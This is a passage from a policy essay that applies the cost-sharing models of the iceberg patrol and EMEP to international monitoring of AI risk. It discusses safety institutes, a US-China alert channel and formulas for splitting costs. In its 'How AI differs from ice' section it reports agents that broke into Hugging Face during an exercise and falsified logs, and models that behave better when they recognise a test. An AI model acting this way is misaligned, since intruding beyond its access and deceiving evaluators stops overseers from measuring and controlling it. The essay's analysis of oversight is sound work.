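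The protocol took more than three years to enter into force. At least nineteen states in the area first had to join, and together they had to account for more than 40 percent of the UN's budget. The dates suggest that France's ratification in October 1987 brought the total past 40 percent. These requirements protected the first members from financing the programme alone, but they left EMEP without binding contributions until the protocol took effect.

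A table set each country's share of EMEP's costs, such as 20.78 percent for the Soviet Union, 2.66 percent for Sweden and 0.02 percent for Liechtenstein. EMEP later calculated the shares from the UN's scale of assessments, which divides the UN's expenses among member states mainly by their ability to pay. A country's share therefore does not depend on how much pollution it emits or receives, so governments can fund the measurements without first agreeing on those amounts, which the measurements could help establish.

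Unlike the ice patrol's old percentages, EMEP's are based on a scale that the UN revises, and the protocol also requires governments to consider changes every six years. Governments approve EMEP's budget a year in advance, which the ice patrol's contributors cannot do. The shared budget covers only the international centres' work, and a government may pay in kind. East Germany insisted on paying in its own currency, which EMEP could spend only on East German goods and services.

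Not every government pays its mandatory contribution on time. UNECE (2004) and UNECE (2008), budget papers from the UN commission that oversees the convention, both report on contributions that were still outstanding. The protocol sets no penalty for late payment, but these papers put pressure on governments by showing what each has paid. The ice patrol's published accounts do not have to show this. Countries outside the monitored area have no duty to pay, though UNECE (2000) reports that Canada and the United States were making voluntary contributions in 2000.

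### The ice patrol among the four

| | Ice patrol | Iceland and Greenland | Weather ships | EMEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | United States | Iceland and Denmark | Seven governments | Three international centres |
| Formula | Tonnage of each state's ships | Charges on aircraft; states pay the rest by crossings | Ships or cash, based 80% on crossings | Fixed percentages, later the UN scale |
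| Payment record | Foreign states paid 66–74% for 1985–89 | Canada in credit by 2003 | Sixteen regular cash payers in 1968 | Some payments outstanding in 2004 and 2008 |
| Non-payers | United States bears the cost | Other airlines cover missed charges | Consultation, then a conference | Named in reports, no penalty |
| Outcome | Still running | Still running | Ended after new technology replaced it | Still collecting contributions in 2008 |

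The weather ships are the best evidence that a jointly financed service needs a lasting hazard to survive. They had capable operators, a yearly count of users and more and more contributors, but governments stopped paying for them once they could get the same information in other ways. Icebergs still threaten ships, and no new technology has yet made the patrol's warnings unnecessary.

Governments agree on shares more easily when they can measure how much each state uses a service, but EMEP has managed without such a measure. Low cost does not seem essential either, since the air navigation services cost far more than the patrol. They may have survived because airlines pay most of the cost. When governments had to pay for the expensive weather ships themselves, they argued repeatedly about their shares.

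The comparison is less useful for judging how much a willing operator matters, because all four services had one. The American threat to leave in 1953 suggests that losing a major operator would have been serious, but the United States changed its mind, so this was never tested. A better comparison would also include services that governments proposed but never started because nobody would run them.

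The cases are also not independent. Many of the same governments took part in all four, and Pandya says the weather-ship agreement strongly influenced the agreements with Denmark and Iceland. If these countries were unusually willing to cooperate after the war, that might be as good an explanation for the survival of their joint services as any feature of the treaties.

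## What the model could offer for monitoring AI risk

No published work on AI governance appears to use the ice patrol as a model. The usual precedents are nuclear. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites several papers that draw lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency or the history of the atomic bomb, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) looks at security agreements and the bodies that monitor them. Microsoft's *Global Governance* adds ICAO, for its technical standards, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for building scientific consensus. According to the blog Duck of Minerva, political discussion of AI "scarcely mentions the sea". Khan says even international lawyers know little about the ice patrol, which may be why nobody has tried the comparison.

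The model is worth trying for AI risk because the patrol has a narrower job than a nuclear inspectorate. It finds a danger, warns everyone and splits the bill among states, without telling any ship what to do. AI risk is also unlikely to disappear soon, and governments are willing to do some of the monitoring, two conditions that seem to help joint services last. However, there is no agreed way to count who benefits from the monitoring.

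### Who watches for AI risk now, and who pays

The risks include people using AI to attack computers or develop weapons. They also include unintended harm by AI agents, which carry out long tasks without constant instructions. Governments watch for these risks mainly through national institutes that test the most capable models.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded of these in the world, according to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*. The British science department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that, through 2029/30. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million. If the Treasury spread that evenly over the last three years of the plan, the institute would have £100 million in each of those years.

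The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, has had no permanent leader for months and has stopped publishing its research.

Congress may give it more. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law. In November, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business daily Vedomosti, reported that Republicans hoped to pass a bill before Democrats take control of the House in January. The bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

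Ten members cooperate through an international network founded in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Britain became the coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network finished its first guidance on testing in July 2026. The guidance should make results from different institutes easier to compare, but the institutes still answer to their own governments.

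Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the International AI Safety Report, which reviews published research for governments. Britain supplies its secretariat. The report helps governments agree on the evidence, but it does not test models or warn of particular incidents, so it is more like an annual review of ice conditions than the patrol's daily bulletin. Independent evaluators do test models, at the invitation of the companies that make them.

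#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first tried under President Biden to set up an emergency channel for AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

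The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, tried again on 20 September 2026, when he proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The summit between the two presidents that week ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the governments agreed to set up a channel.

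In mid-November, it was still unclear how the channel would work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

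SOLAS sets no threshold for reporting ice, which works fairly well at sea because an unnecessary report does a ship little harm. A company that reports an AI incident may face lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, so it has more reason to argue that the incident was too small to report.

### How AI differs from ice

An iceberg does not react to the aircraft looking for it, so the patrol can estimate how many a flight will miss. That estimate is harder to make for AI systems, because they can hide what they do. VOA cites a report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

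A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose it would take a dangerous action in 10 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognises four tests out of five and behaves well in those. Testers would see the dangerous action in only 2 percent of tests. Running thousands more tests would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the 10 percent rate in ordinary use.

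Testers also have trouble deciding what to measure. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older methods check only an agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes along the way. There is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

#### Permission to look

Anyone with a suitable aircraft can search the high seas for icebergs, but a company decides who may test its unreleased models. The large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and skip their evaluations altogether, according to the Associated Press. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that government institutes need close relations with the leading companies to get access, and that this closeness risks regulatory capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the industry it watches. An institute that publishes a damning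 result may find it harder to get access to the company's next model.

Doubling the ice patrol's budget would let it fly more often, but an AI institute with twice the staff could still test only what companies or the law let it see.

#### Who is in danger

Icebergs endanger ships that choose to cross a known area, and each ship's flag identifies the government responsible for it. But AI can harm people who have nothing to do with the technology. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Any country with websites had reason to worry, even if it had no AI industry.

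Another difference is that icebergs form naturally, so the patrol can reasonably charge only the countries whose ships benefit from its warnings. But companies build AI models and profit from them, so there is a good argument for charging those companies, or the countries where they are based, for the cost of monitoring the models.

#### What others could do with the information

In peacetime, knowing an iceberg's position gives one country almost no advantage over another, but the results of an AI test may reveal how capable a rival's best model is or how to get around its safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute therefore recommends openness about methods but "selective disclosure" of sensitive details, such as data on biological or cyber threats.

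This secrecy would make it easier to exclude non-payers. When Congress tried in 2014 to restrict ice data to ships of paying countries, the patrol's open broadcasts made this difficult. An AI institute could send its confidential findings only to the governments that had paid. But a warning about an attack on hospitals would then not reach hospitals in other countries, and intruders could use a poorly protected network abroad to get into a network in a paying country. The institute would probably have to share urgent warnings widely and reserve only its detailed results for contributors.

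#### What to do after a warning

A captain who receives an iceberg warning can change course without asking anyone. For some AI warnings, the response is nearly as simple. In October 2026, the owner of a website that ran on PHP could take the site offline and wait for a fix, regardless of what other owners did.

A warning that a company had lost control of a model would be much harder to act on. Other governments might want the company to shut the model down or stop training its successor, but only the company or its home government could order that. They would need to agree beforehand on who decides and how much evidence is enough. The ice patrol offers no help with this. Its arrangement suits warnings that each recipient can act on alone, such as those about software flaws. Even these would need some care, because an early public warning could also help attackers find the flaws.

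### What could replace tonnage

Tonnage works as a basis for dividing the ice patrol's costs because customs officials already record it, it roughly matches each country's use of the service, and a government can't easily change it to save a few thousand dollars. None of the obvious measures for dividing the cost of monitoring AI risk meets all three conditions.

| Basis | Can outsiders measure it? | Who would pay most? | How could a country lower its share? |
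|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, from chips and electricity use | Countries where companies train large models | Have its companies train models abroad |
| Revenue from AI | Easily for listed companies, less so for private ones | The sellers' or the buyers' countries, depending on the rule | Let companies record sales elsewhere |
| Users | Companies can count accounts, but not people | Countries with large online populations | Underreport, or run models privately |
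| National income | Yes, from published statistics | Countries with large economies | With difficulty |

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by their average speed and the time they run. For example, 100,000 chips that each average 400 trillion calculations a second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. An outsider might be able to count the chips but not know their average speed. If that speed could be anywhere from a quarter to half of the chips' top speed, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

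Compute is also easy to move. Chinese AI developers could rent restricted American chips in data centres outside China, a loophole that the US Commerce Department tried to close in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A levy on compute would give companies another reason to train models in a country without one, much as shipowners register their ships in Panama or Malta. Under a levy, governments would also be asked to disclose figures that they may regard as strategic.

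Revenue is a better guide to who profits from AI, but a company can give its model away and earn nothing from it directly. Governments would also have to decide whether to charge the country where the company is based or the country where its customers live. Counting users would be most like charging by tonnage. But a poor country with many users would pay more than a rich one with few, and nobody can count the people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

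Dividing the cost by national income would probably cause the fewest arguments, though income doesn't measure a country's role in AI. EMEP's scale similarly let its members pay for measuring air pollution before they had settled who caused it. AI monitoring has a similar problem, since one of its purposes would be to find out where the danger comes from.

#### An invented example with two denominators

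In a hypothetical example, Northland runs an AI monitoring institute for $80 million a year. Eastland and Westland help pay for it, but a fourth country, Southland, does not. Northland has 400 million AI users, Eastland 250 million, Westland 150 million and Southland 200 million. Most of the large AI companies are in Southland, which accounts for 80 percent of training compute, compared with 10 percent for Northland and 5 percent each for Eastland and Westland.

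Each contributor's share could be a fraction of the contributors' total, as under the ice patrol's old rule, or of the total for all countries, as under the present one. Northland pays the rest.

| $ million | Users, contributors only | Users, all countries | Compute, contributors only | Compute, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 40 | 48 | 40 | 72 |
| Eastland | 25 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
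| Westland | 15 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| Southland | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the countries divide the cost by users, Southland's share is $16 million. When they count only contributors, Northland covers $8 million of this, Eastland $5 million and Westland $3 million. When they count all countries, Northland covers the whole $16 million. If they divide the cost by compute, Southland's share is $64 million, and under the present rule Northland must pay all of it.

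The ice patrol's rule is therefore affordable only when the operator is rich compared with the countries that don't pay. The United States can absorb the cost of warning Bahamian and Maltese ships. If Britain ran a shared AI institute and neither the United States nor China contributed, Britain would have to pay most of the bill, like Northland. Dividing the cost by national income would not help, because those two countries also have the largest economies.

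Dividing the cost among contributors alone would protect the operator but make the group less stable. If Westland left, Eastland's user-based bill would rise from $25 million to $30.8 million. Members could limit this by charging part of the cost to companies that sell in their markets, as airlines are charged to cross Icelandic airspace. They could then collect money from Southland's companies without Southland's consent, as long as those companies wanted to keep their customers.

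### One operator for many governments

One good test of an AI model, like one search for ice, can serve ten governments, so ten separate tests of the same model waste skilled staff and computing time. These resources are scarce enough that France's institute published advice for the network on what to test first when time, access and expertise are limited. If a single operator ran the tests, fewer people would also handle sensitive results, and companies would not have to prepare ten versions of the same access agreement.

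Britain's institute is an obvious candidate to monitor AI risk. It has the money, coordinates the network and already tests powerful models before their release. The 1914 convention shows that a group of governments can give one member a job and pay for it before any treaty is in force.

Some duplication is still useful, but a second institute that used the same tests would probably make many of the same mistakes, much as a second ice flight tends to miss the same icebergs as the first. It would be better to pay another institute to check important results with different methods than to have all ten repeat the standard test.

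#### Dependence on the operator

When the patrol lost its aircraft in 2025, the governments paying for it could do nothing about it. Governments that relied on the American AI centre would have fared even worse. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and by August Congress was asking why the centre no longer published its reports. Besides yearly accounts like the ice patrol's, contributors to a shared institute would need at least a vote on the budget and a right to see results that the operator decided not to publish.

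A British operator would also depend on American companies for access to many of the most important models, and Washington could undermine the institute by discouraging those companies from granting it. The ice patrol doesn't have this weakness, because no country can similarly stop it from observing icebergs.

#### Conflicts of interest

The United States gains nothing by misreporting an iceberg, but a government with its own AI industry may gain a good deal from a lenient report on one of its companies or a harsh one on a foreign competitor. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American centre, wrote that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the administration could alter or tone down the findings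 to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Britain has mixed motives too. When the government announced £120 million for its institute, it also announced £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British laboratory for biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute that tests the companies' models, so the gift does not directly compromise the tests, but it does give the government a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

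#### Rivalry

Rivals can share iceberg warnings because no one benefits from hitting an iceberg. With AI, governments fear that a shared safety measure will slow them down more than it slows their competitors. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal for limits on a capability as "a trap".

American policy gives China reason to be suspicious. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent presents the agreement on military AI as separate from the two countries' competition, and adds that the United States is tightening China's access to advanced chips. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included that agreement. China is therefore unlikely to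 pay an American or British institute to inspect Chinese models. Exchanging alerts would require much less of either side, because each would still do its own testing and decide what to report.

### Proposals for shared monitoring

Several proposals would give governments shared information about AI incidents. The Carnegie Council (2023) suggested a Global AI Observatory, whose first task would be to run a standard international database of incidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, argues for an information sharing and analysis centre, a neutral body that would collect reports on risks and help companies warn one another quickly. Workshop participants thought that governments might have to maintain the reporting systems, especially for risks too diffuse for any one company to see.

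*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticizes joint assessments of the most advanced models because few countries take part and the standards and procedures are confined to those countries. It proposes a common classification of risks, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for rating nuclear accidents. Such a classification would help with the threshold problem in the US-China channel, since the two governments could agree to report everything above a certain level.

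More ambitious schemes would add enforcement powers. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals into seven models, ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty and reports that many researchers consider existing international initiatives insufficient.

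These proposals mainly concern what a body should do, and governments could attach a cost formula to any of them. The objections suggest that the formula would matter less than the body's independence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that an AI version of the IPCC would face commercial and geopolitical pressure, because developers have strong incentives to play down the risks of their systems. Broad membership would make such a body more legitimate but also expose it to more of that pressure.

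At the November summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A warning service modelled on the ice patrol would not regulate anyone, which might make it easier for his government to accept. But the service would need incident reports from companies, and a law would probably have to compel them to report. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill to expand such reporting, and Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

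The international network could try cost sharing without waiting for a treaty or for China. Its members could choose one newly released model, ask one institute to test it by the methods they agreed in Seoul, and split the bill in proportion to national income. Because the model would already be on the market, the institute would depend less on its maker's permission. Even if the bill were only a few million pounds, the trial would show which governments would pay for another country's work, and whether they trusted the results enough not to repeat the tests themselves.
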